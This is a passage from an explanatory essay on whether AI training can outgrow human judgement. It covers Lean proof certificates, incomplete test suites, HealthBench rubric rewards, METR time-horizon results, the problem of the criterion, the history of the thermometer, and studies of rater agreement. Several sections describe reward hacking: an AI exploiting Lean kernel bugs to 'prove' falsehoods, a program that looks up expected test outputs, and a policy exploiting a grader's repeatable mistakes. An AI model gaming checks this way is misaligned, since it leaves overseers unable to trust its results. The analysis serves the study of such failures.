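A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. A program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows by fixed rules from the axioms and what came before. The check is mechanical, so a proof of 17 million lines takes longer to check than one of ten lines but requires no more insight. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms under the definitions in the file.

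Lean's kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines a prime as any odd number. The proof is then trivial, because an even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1, which are both odd. Lean would accept it. Subtler mismatches can come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when Lean treats both as natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative.

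The checker can also be faulty. Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks an AI with enough incentive could exploit such bugs to prove something false. He wants these bugs fixed urgently. So far, though, no AI result with a Lean certificate has needed to be retracted, while several without one have.

The formal statement can take a lot of work, as a dispute over physics shows. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory. Such theories describe the strong and weak nuclear forces, and physicists had long used them without a rigorous construction in four dimensions. OpenAI gave its material to a committee of five theorists.

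The committee first checked whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Douglas and colleagues later wrote that a computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as a test was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed.

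In blog posts collected with *First Concrete Evidence for String Theory*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that OpenAI's press release was still misleading because it presented the result as part of a famous prize problem. According to Woit, the problem's official description excludes this kind of existence proof unless mathematicians also establish further properties of the theory, such as a mass gap, which means that the lightest particle has a mass above zero. Woit's objection is about the theorem's significance, which a proof checker cannot assess.

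For the Riemann hypothesis, people have less to do, because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on it. They can read it in minutes and leave the computer to check the 17.4 million lines. This division of work is unusually favourable, and it depends on people having spent a long time making the question precise.

### Who writes the tests

Critics argue that automatic checks still depend on human judgement and so do not escape the circularity. Someone has to write the answer key, test suite or definitions, and training will favour whatever satisfies them.

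Suppose developers want a program that finds the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle number once the list is in order, or the average of the middle two if the list has an even length. The developers write three tests but forget to include a list of even length.

| What the program does | Test: 3, 1, 2 | Test: 9 | Test: 8, 2, 5, 1, 4 | No test: 1, 2, 3, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
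| Takes the middle number without sorting | 1 (fails) | 9 | 5 (fails) | 3 |
| Sorts, then always takes a single number | 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Looks up the three expected outputs | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Sorts, and averages the middle two if necessary | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |

Three of the four programs pass every test, but only the one in the bottom row is correct. In a hypothetical sample of 16 programs, four are correct, eight always take a single number and four do not sort. The correct programs and the eight flawed ones get the same advantage, so the tests don't steer training towards either kind. If training eliminates the programs that do not sort and keeps the other two kinds in the same proportion, every program will pass the tests, but two thirds of them will be wrong.

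If the tests for a median function include only lists of odd length, the developers can fix the gap by adding a list of even length, provided they think of it. But if they believe the median of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 3 rather than 2.5, the new test will reject correct programs and reward flawed ones. Training will then teach the model the developers' mistake, as it would a rater's, whereas without the test the mistake would only have gone unpenalised.

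Adding random tests is an unreliable way to catch rare bugs. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, 34 random tests have a 71% chance of all missing it (0.99^34 ≈ 0.71). Wen and colleagues' answer key had about that many tests for each problem. A reviewer who understands the code may spot the missing case at once, so in some respects a person can be a better check than a test suite.

Rewards from the physical world have the same weakness. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could learn from signals such as the user's resting heart rate. Beta blockers lower resting heart rate without making anyone fitter, so an assistant that optimised this signal alone might recommend them to healthy people. Combining it with sleep and activity data would help, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each signal.

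Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network combine measurements into a reward that fits the user's stated goal, and that the user's satisfaction gradually correct the combination. User feedback is then the top-level goal, and measured signals are the means of pursuing it. Human judgement still has a role, but unlike a rater, the user says what they want and how things turned out, and does not have to predict which advice will work. A small amount of such feedback could guide a great deal of learning from measurements, though it might guide it badly if users are satisfied with advice that harms them slowly.

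### Rubrics for medical answers

Many useful answers cannot be checked against a stored solution or a test suite. Developers have tried to extend automatic rewards to these answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria, each worth some points. A language model reads an answer, decides which criteria it meets and adds up the points.

Automatic checks have been tested in medicine. HealthBench is a collection of 5,000 health-related cases with rubrics annotated by experts. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of the cases to train models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, with a larger language model as the main grader, and kept the other 1,000 for evaluation. Evaluating on new cases can reveal whether a model has merely memorised its training cases, but not whether the rubrics in both sets share an error.

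Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller gives 5 points for stating the right dose, 3 for asking about other medicines and 2 for explaining when to see a doctor. It subtracts 4 points for telling the user to double the dose if the pain continues. HealthBench divides an answer's points by the total of the positive ones, which is 10 here. An answer that only gives the right dose scores 50%, and so does one that gives a wrong dose but asks about other medicines and explains when to see a doctor. Each criterion might be sensible, but the weights let less important points make up for a dangerous mistake.

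*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calculated HealthBench scores in a second way, giving answers credit for each undesirable thing they avoided. In the painkiller example, avoiding the bad advice would then earn 4 points out of 14, so a blank page would score 29%. The models in training scored higher throughout under this method because they already avoided most of what the rubrics penalised. Choosing between the two methods is a human judgement about what a good score should mean.

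The criteria can also encourage a model to add material rather than leave it out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that 90.2% of the criteria in the custom rubrics it studied rewarded the presence of something, and only 8.6% rewarded its absence. HealthBench's rubrics were more balanced, with 76.1% rewarding presence and 22.5% absence. The patterns from the custom rubrics were weaker there, which is consistent with the imbalance being part of the problem.

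Even with a perfect rubric, the grader may apply it differently from a doctor. If the two agree on each of ten criteria 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all ten for only about 35% of answers. Random disagreements mostly average out over many answers. But a grader that counts any mention of a doctor as advice to see one makes a repeatable mistake, which the policy can learn to exploit in training. Comparing the grader with doctors on ordinary answers might not reveal the mistake, since those answers may rarely trigger it. Developers would have to repeat the comparison on answers from the trained policy, which again requires expert opinion.

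### Progress where answers are hard to score

If automatic checks are an important cause of recent progress, models should be better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks without them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has found something like this.

A model's time horizon, one of METR's measures, is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were around one hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

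The results were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are still improving on hard-to-score tasks. Skills learned from checkable tasks may therefore partly carry over, though better pretraining could also explain some of the improvement.

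In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Developers also have to choose a measure of success before they can automate a check, so models that excel at meeting a specification may still be unreliable at writing one.

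The comparison is limited because METR can count passed tests without asking anyone's opinion, but relied on its own staff to judge the proposed evaluations. The staff may have overlooked a good idea. Researchers have no withheld answer key for checking such judgements, and they might find it difficult to recognise a model with much better judgement than theirs.

### Which claims the checks answer

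Automatic checks refute the ceiling claim for AI training in general, but not for RLHF. They refute it most strongly for games with fixed rules and theorems with agreed formal statements, where a program can recognise success that people cannot. They also refute it for calculations with known answers and programs with thorough tests, but only as far as the answer key or tests can tell correct results from incorrect ones.

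The claim that models inherit human errors still holds with automatic checks, but more narrowly. Raters' mistakes about whether a proof is valid no longer affect the model, but mistakes in the definitions, tests or rubric do. These are often easier to correct, because a missing test only has to be added once, whereas each new group of raters may share the same false belief.

The claim that no independent test exists is false for formal proofs, which anyone can check again, ideally with different software. For programs, a second test suite written by other people provides a partial independent test. A second check of this kind helps much less with medical advice scored by rubric, where the best independent test would be what happened to the patients, which developers seldom know. For how warm a reply should sound, there may be nothing for an automatic check to measure except what somebody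 prefers.

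## The case that human judgement is itself the standard

Defenders of RLHF can point to cases like the warmth of a reply. On questions of taste, value and acceptable risk, there may be no truth beyond raters' judgement for them to miss. If so, relying on raters is not a fault, because no better source of information exists, even in principle.

The argument has a strong and a moderate form. In the strong form, a joke is good or a tone suitable because people judge it to be, much as a candidate wins an election by getting the most votes. On this view, a rater might press the wrong button but cannot be wrong about whether the joke is good. In the moderate form, the standard is what people would judge if they had the relevant facts and time to think, and a quick rating is only evidence of that judgement.

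Suppose a rater compares two wedding speeches and prefers the one with a joke about the groom's former girlfriend. Ten minutes later the rater imagines the bride's parents listening and prefers the other. On the strong view, the speech with the joke was better until the rater's preference changed. On the moderate view, the other speech was better all along, and the first rating was a mistake. If most raters read quickly and laugh, a model trained on their ratings will write speeches that the same raters would reject on reflection. The claim that models inherit raters' errors is therefore compatible with the moderate view but not with the strong one, because on the strong view the ratings contain no errors.

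### Checking judgement with judgement

Critics may still object to using human judgement to check human judgement. The worry is much older than AI. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm called it the problem of the criterion. People need a criterion to sort knowledge from error, but to find out whether a criterion is any good, they have to test it against things they already know.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* lists three responses to the problem of the criterion. Sceptics conclude that nobody can say how much people know. Methodists start with a criterion and accept what follows from it. Particularists start with clear cases and reject any criterion that conflicts with them. In an example from the encyclopedia entry *Epistemology, Circularity in*, a particularist rejects a criterion because it implies that I do not know I was alive yesterday. Chisholm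 favoured particularism, but in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) he also stresses "how unappealing, in the end, each of the possible solutions is".

RLHF resembles particularism, since raters judge particular answers and nobody has to state a rule. Constitutional AI is closer to methodism because developers begin with written principles. Both are still circular, because someone who doubts the ratings will ask for a principle, and someone who doubts the principle will want to see which answers it favours.

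William Alston studied a related kind of circularity. A person might test their memory against an old diary, but they rely on memory to recognise the diary as their own. Alston called an argument epistemically circular if it defends a source of belief with premises that come from that source. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he argued that people can defend basic sources such as perception, memory and reasoning only in this way. In his own *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), Alston was nevertheless mostly optimistic about whether people can be justified in trusting them.

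If this kind of circularity discredited ratings, it would also discredit eyesight. But Alston's point does not show that ratings are reliable, because a fortune teller could also ask a crystal ball whether crystal balls work. It seems important that a check can fail, as when a diary contradicts a memory. Raters who are asked whether their ratings were right will nearly always say yes. Showing them the same two answers a month later, in the opposite order, also relies on their judgement, but it is a stronger test because they may choose differently.

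### Revising principles and judgements together

Coherentists think beliefs gain support by fitting together, without needing a starting point that is beyond doubt, and that people may revise any belief to improve the fit. Nelson Goodman described the rules of logic this way in the 1950s. People give up a rule if it allows an inference they refuse to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the end point reflective equilibrium.

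Suppose a team is deciding how a chatbot should handle bad news. The team starts with a principle and two judgements about specific cases.

- **Principle:** a reply should not volunteer upsetting information.
- **First judgement:** if a user who wants help with a letter mentions chest pain spreading down one arm, the reply should warn of a heart attack.
- **Second judgement:** if a user asks for comments on the style of a business plan, a reply that praises the style is excellent, even though the plan will cost the user her savings because it depends on a licence she cannot get.

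The principle conflicts with the first judgement. The team is much surer of the judgement, so it changes the principle to allow upsetting information that a user needs to avoid serious harm. The principle now conflicts with the second judgement, but this time the team finds the principle more convincing and decides it was wrong to call the reply excellent.

The team has corrected one of its own ratings using only its other judgements and some ordinary facts, which is the kind of correction the moderate form depends on. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) hold in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people must ultimately test formal theories of moral reasoning against human judgements, but that these theories can still express precisely what people would endorse on reflection.

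Coherent judgements can still be bad, though. If every member of the team looked down on people with little education, their principles and judgements could be perfectly consistent and share the prejudice. Two teams with different starting points might also reach different equilibria, and the method provides no way to decide which is better.

### How the thermometer overruled the hand

The history of the thermometer shows that a standard can correct the judgements that first gave it authority. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang tells this history in a 2004 book, which NYU's lecture slides *Inventing Temperature* follow chapter by chapter.

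People originally judged heat by touch. The earliest instruments were thermoscopes, in which a fluid expanded as it warmed. They had no numbers, but they could show which of two things was hotter, and people trusted them because the fluid generally rose when things felt hotter. When touch and the thermoscope disagreed, people sided with the thermoscope. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has just been in cold, while a thermoscope in the lukewarm water stays at the same level.

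Chang explains this with a "principle of respect". A new standard must agree with the old one well enough for people to accept that it measures the same thing, but it need not agree everywhere. Sensation was the earlier standard, but it did not have "unconditional authority".

To put numbers on the scale, instrument makers needed fixed points, which are temperatures that can be reproduced reliably. They tried the temperatures of melting butter, deep cellars and blood. Even the boiling point of water varied. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and at normal pressure the water then did not boil until it reached 112.2 °C. Boiling water worked as a fixed point largely because ordinary water contains air.

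Thermometers filled with different liquids also gave different readings. Makers could set mercury, alcohol and water thermometers to match at freezing and boiling, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature, makers would already have needed a correct thermometer.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault made progress without answering that question by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, according to the NYU slides on Chang's second chapter. Mercury thermometers disagreed. At 350 °C by the air thermometer, mercury in one kind of glass read 360.5 and mercury in another read 354. Two thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. Regnault had to assume little more than that a thing cannot have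 two temperatures at once. He could rule out mercury thermometers because they disagreed, although he had not proved that air thermometers were right.

*Sensory Measurements* (Barwich and Chang, 2015) describes how scientists then used gas thermometers to correct mercury ones, and later found that gas thermometers only approximated the absolute temperature that William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, had defined around 1850. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage starts from the one before and may correct it.

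### Whether ratings could improve in the same way

Like the starting point of this history, human ratings are right often enough about ordinary answers to serve as a first standard. The history's other features are harder to find in RLHF.

The fluid in a thermoscope expands with heat regardless of what anyone feels. If a device were instead built to predict what people would report, the best version would call lukewarm water cool for a hand that had just left hot water. A reward model is like this second device, because developers train it to reproduce raters' reports, including their illusions. A better analogue of the thermoscope would be a measurement that doesn't come from ratings, such as whether a user returned the next day with the same problem.

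Regnault could also treat disagreement as a sign of a faulty instrument. Disagreement between two raters about a dose of medicine is likewise a sign that one of them is wrong. But two raters can disagree about a joke without either being wrong, so the strong form of the claim cannot use this test. Agreement can also mislead if the methods are not independent. When potters and chemists measured temperatures too high for mercury thermometers, they eventually rejected Josiah Wedgwood's method, which relied on the shrinking of clay, in favour of several others that agreed reasonably well with each other. Those methods used different physical effects, such as how much ice a hot object melted. Two reward models trained on the same ratings are far less independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

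A policy in training also adapts to the reward model, whereas water does not adapt to the thermometer. De Luc had to work for weeks to find conditions in which the boiling point failed as a fixed point, but optimisation can lead a policy to outputs on which the reward model fails without anyone looking for them.

Human reports may still become good measurements. Barwich and Chang argue that research on smell has made progress by iteration. Doctors test smell partly because its loss can be an early symptom of Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease. In one common test, people try to identify odours, but they may fail because they have trouble with words rather than with smelling. Another test measures whether people sniff differently in response to a bad smell. If someone cannot identify an odour but their sniffing changes, their nose has probably detected it.

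Barwich and Chang are responding to the philosopher Eran Tal, who doubts that well-being questionnaires can become stable measures as thermometers did. Ratings of warmth or helpfulness look more like those questionnaires than like smell tests, because it is less clear what could serve the role that sniffing has in a smell test.

### Whether there is one human judgement

Some researchers deny that people's ratings reflect a single underlying quantity in the way that a thermometer's readings reflect temperature. In their view, it is therefore a mistake to speak of "the" human judgement.

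*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) draws on experiments in which people read medical sentences and chose the relation each one expressed between two terms. One sentence said that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War and that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Some readers thought it said that antibiotics treat typhus, and others thought it said that they prevent it. When another sentence called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, readers all agreed. Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement contains information, in this case about how clear a sentence is.

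They therefore replace the single correct label with a score for each relation:

score = votes for the relation / √(sum of the squared votes for every relation)

If 12 of 15 readers choose "treats" and 3 choose "prevents", the scores are 0.97 and 0.24. If the split is 8 to 7, the scores are 0.75 and 0.66. A majority vote would record "treats" both times and lose the difference in agreement. *Empirical methodology for crowdsourcing ground truth* compares such labels with majority votes in four areas, including news events and the interpretation of sounds, and concludes that good labels require measuring disagreement.

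Experts did not settle the matter, since medical experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences in one of the experiments. They also tended to mark relations they knew to be true, even if the sentence did not state them. For example, they marked a causal link in a sentence about haemophilia and a related joint disease, while ordinary readers, who took the words more literally, marked no relation. The ordinary readers' labels were more useful for teaching a machine to read, though somebody compiling a list of medical facts might want the experts' labels.

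Aroyo and Welty also claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". This goes well beyond their evidence. Readers can reasonably differ over whether a sentence says that antibiotics treat typhus, but their interpretations don't affect whether antibiotics treat it. Their method also has to separate interpretation from error, which it does by marking people as unreliable if they persistently disagree with everyone else. On a question with a tempting wrong answer, that rule could remove the only person who was right.

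Researchers who call themselves perspectivists want datasets to keep people's individual labels instead of merging them. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews work from 2020 to 2025 and argues that the usual idea of ground truth wrongly treats human disagreement as technical noise. The case for keeping separate labels is strongest when each side has a worked-out view, as with the psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), who had conflicting clinical philosophies.

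Keeping the labels separate only postpones a decision, however, because a chatbot must eventually give an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that training on several people's ratings amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an answer more points the higher each voter ranks it. Suppose three of five raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B wins although most raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would have won by three votes to two.

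The strong form is therefore incomplete. "What people judge good" has no definite answer until somebody has chosen the people, the options and the rule for combining votes, and the ratings do not determine those choices.

### Preferences as evidence about a standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target even for a single person. They point out that raters in RLHF usually answer questions such as how well a reply follows an instruction, rather than report what they want for themselves, so their ratings are data about a standard like helpfulness. People's preferences can differ from their judgements about what meets a standard. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but the same users might judge, all things considered, that developers should not offer one.

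On this view, people also build preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, and the preference alone records only the result. If a model learns that people preferred a blunt reply but not that they valued its honesty, it has little basis for predicting what they would want in a new situation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings may not reflect a genuine preference.

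A single reward also implies that people can always weigh one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may find neither option better, but this doesn't mean they find them equal, because a free plane ticket would break a tie but would hardly settle this choice.

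A reward model cannot represent the difference. Suppose raters split evenly between advice to stay and advice to move, so both score the same, and the ticket adds 0.2 to the score for moving. If the starting policy gives each equally often and the drift penalty has strength 0.1, the trained policy recommends moving exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, times as often as staying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would instead help the person understand the choice and leave the decision to them.

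"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and argues that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. This proposal rejects preference as the target but keeps human judgement as the final authority. It is a version of the moderate form of the case, in which the standard is considered judgement, and here that judgement is a society's.

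### When people take back their ratings

The strong form is hardest to reconcile with cases where people reject their earlier judgements. Suppose a user asks about a mole that has changed shape, and a chatbot replies kindly that most moles are harmless. The user gives the reply top marks for reassurance. A doctor later finds a melanoma, and the user learns that any changing mole needs an examination. The user will probably think they were wrong to rate the reply so highly, rather than that it was excellent at the time and has since become bad.

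Large numbers of people have also changed their judgements of acceptable risk after learning new facts. In the late 1950s, many doctors and patients considered thalidomide a suitable drug for nausea in pregnancy. They changed their minds in the early 1960s, when they learned that it caused severe birth defects. How much risk is acceptable may be a question of value, but their original judgement depended on a false belief about how large the risk was.

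Some changes of mind are only changes in taste. Someone who gives up sugar may come to find sweet tea revolting without thinking they were wrong to enjoy it before. People distinguish between a change in taste and the correction of an error, but the strong form leaves no room for this distinction because it makes every sincere rating correct when given. Aroyo and Welty similarly want labels to change over time, which suits labels for the popularity of music better than labels for the mole.

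A defender could reply that the most recent judgement is the one that counts, but if months of conversation with a flattering chatbot have taught a user to prefer flattery, the user's latest judgement will endorse the flattery that distorted it. The moderate form, which asks what the user would think if informed, handles missing facts better but also has difficulty with this case. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, a preference that changes through addiction or oppression is not better informed than the old one, and it is not obvious how to decide which changes are legitimate. Any answer will be another human judgement, which brings back the problem of the criterion.

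Philosophers have long tried to define the good as what an ideally informed observer would approve of, and in 2004 Yudkowsky made a related proposal for AI, based on what humanity would want on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how to put such ideals into practice. Although developers cannot collect ideal judgements, they could collect better ones by showing raters facts they lacked when they first rated an answer, giving them more time, and asking whether they stand by the rating.

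This test would miss some errors, especially prejudices that raters still hold after reflection. But if raters mostly changed their ratings in the same direction, for instance by marking down replies they had found reassuring, this would reveal a systematic error. Training could copy that error into a model even on questions where human judgement is the only standard.

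## How reliable human ratings are

Defenders and critics of RLHF agree that raters make mistakes, but disagree about whether those mistakes are mostly random, and so cancel out in a large panel, or shared among raters. The reliability figure developers have most often published is the rate at which two raters agree.

### Agreement in the founding studies

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports how often people agreed on the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired raters only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. The paper also calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose ratings trained it, because a good result might only mean that the model had learned their quirks.

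In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters chose between two summaries, so random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Agreement was 72% among raters and 73% among researchers. For InstructGPT, it was 72.6% among the contractors who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had not taken the screening test. Ouyang and colleagues called the InstructGPT rates quite high.

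Agreement is not accuracy, though. If two raters are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This comes to 73% if p is about 84%, but also if p is about 16%, because two people who usually pick the wrong option agree as often as two who usually pick the right one. Raters might be right 84% of the time on every item, or they might be wrong 84% of the time on a misleading fifth of the items and right 84% of the time on the rest. Agreement would be 73% in both cases, but a majority vote would not fix the misleading items. On questions of taste, the 27% disagreement may involve no mistakes.

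The summarisation researchers also found that taking the most common of three raters' choices increased agreement with their own choices from 72% to 77%. If everyone were right about 84% of the time and made mistakes independently, agreement should have risen to about 79%, so the disagreements look much like random noise. But because agreement was measured against the researchers' own choices, a misconception they shared with the raters would have produced the same figures.

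The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed. Agreement may have been higher after discussion because people corrected careless mistakes or because they deferred to their colleagues, and the agreement rate alone can't distinguish between the two.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Experts who share a scoring guide might rate more reliably than contractors. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mental health. The researchers wrote fictional messages from users with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists practised with the scoring guide for 90 minutes. Each then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without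 knowing which model had written it.

The main statistic was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The variance between raters reflects differences in how strict they are overall. The remaining variance comes from slips and differing opinions of particular replies. The ICC is 1 if the raters always agree on a reply's score, and close to 0 if the scores barely depend on which reply is being rated. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" (how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help) to 0.295 for active listening.

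The ICC can be low even when raters give similar scores, if the replies they are rating are much alike. Such similarity is plausible when recent chatbots answer a message about self-harm.

The other statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the disagreement with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

"Chance" here means pairing ratings at random from the whole pool. On boundaries α was −0.203, so the psychiatrists disagreed about 20% more than random pairs of ratings would. This can happen if, for example, one rater always gives a 2 and another always gives a 4. Two ratings drawn at random then match about half the time, but the two ratings of any one reply never match, so α is about −1.

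The psychiatrists also differed in strictness. Rater C gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A had given a 4. Rater C's average was 2.13 and Rater A's was 3.82, a gap of 1.69 points and the largest in the study. A constant difference in strictness is enough to produce a negative α, so the negative value here does not mean that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders.

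In interviews afterwards, Rater C explained that a reply earned a high mark for boundaries only if it reminded the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested seeking help. More generally, A first considered whether a reply could hurt anyone. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made the user close the chat. C stressed that a reply might suit one culture and be completely wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their scores represents none of those philosophies.

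Some of the evidence fits this account less well. The scoring guide defines a 5 for severity as "no foreseeable harm", but Jafari and colleagues interpret C's high scores on the two harm scales as a sign that C saw the most danger. If C followed the guide, C saw the least harm while being the strictest on empathy and boundaries.

They also report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. The average distance between a rating and the mean of the three was 0.598 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD, although it was marginally higher for hallucinations, at 0.602. Disagreement does seem to have been wider where a bad reply could do more damage, but the gap of 0.14 points between suicide and ADHD is small on a five-point scale.

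Each psychiatrist seems to have applied a consistent standard, but the standards differed. A larger panel would make the average ratings more reliable. The average of k raters has a reliability of k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), so even on boundaries, 32 psychiatrists would reach 0.75, which counts as excellent, if the new ones varied as these three did. A different panel of 32 would then give much the same averages. But those averages would be a compromise between philosophies, and their stability would not make it the right one. Jafari and colleagues say that a larger panel could not resolve the disagreement, which is true only in this sense.

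Three raters are enough to show that certified psychiatrists can disagree this much after practising together, but too few to show how common each philosophy is or how another three would have rated the replies. All three also trained in the United States. Each rated each reply only once, so nobody knows whether they would have repeated their own ratings a week later. This makes it hard to say how much of the disagreement was principled.

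The study also has no outcomes to compare the ratings with. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance, so even perfect agreement would have been weak evidence that the psychiatrists were right.

### Whether raters have a preference to report

All of these figures take for granted that a rater has an opinion and reports it. Two studies from 2026 question this.

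In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested raters for choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for the alternative. Psychologists first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each chose the better of two AI-written responses in 20 trials. In four of the trials, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page, labelled as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it.

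Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then displayed the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The swap came after the choice, however, so the experiment does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. Wu also had language models sort the explanations by content. In 69 of the undetected swaps, people gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, and in 42 they gave reasons that fitted the substitute. The other 71 explanations were too vague to classify. The specific explanations matched the original choice more often than the substitute, which suggests that many people did have a preference but did not read the page carefully. Ordinary rating work also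 rarely requires people to explain a choice while the alternative is out of sight.

Wu took the pairs for this experiment from a public dataset that Anthropic had used for RLHF. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which may be more worrying than the experiment's more dramatic result.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on older research about opinion surveys. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion and to be answering out of politeness. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The paper distinguishes them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and from mistakes,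 such as rating a response without reading it.

A person who rates nearly the same thing more than once on a 100-point scale may give it different scores. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, 19.9% of such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 35.7% did.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four mistakes and one a real but unsettled opinion. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could be seen as either balanced or evasive. The cases were selected for their inconsistent ratings, so these proportions do not show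 how common non-attitudes are in general.

PluriHarms also contained requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of two such requests differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

The more consistent half of raters rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If the inconsistency were random noise, the two averages would be about the same. Removing the highly inconsistent raters also reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. Part of the difference could come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The stricter raters'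 consistency also doesn't make them right. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that the inconsistencies cancel out.

### Raters who use AI, and one who cheats

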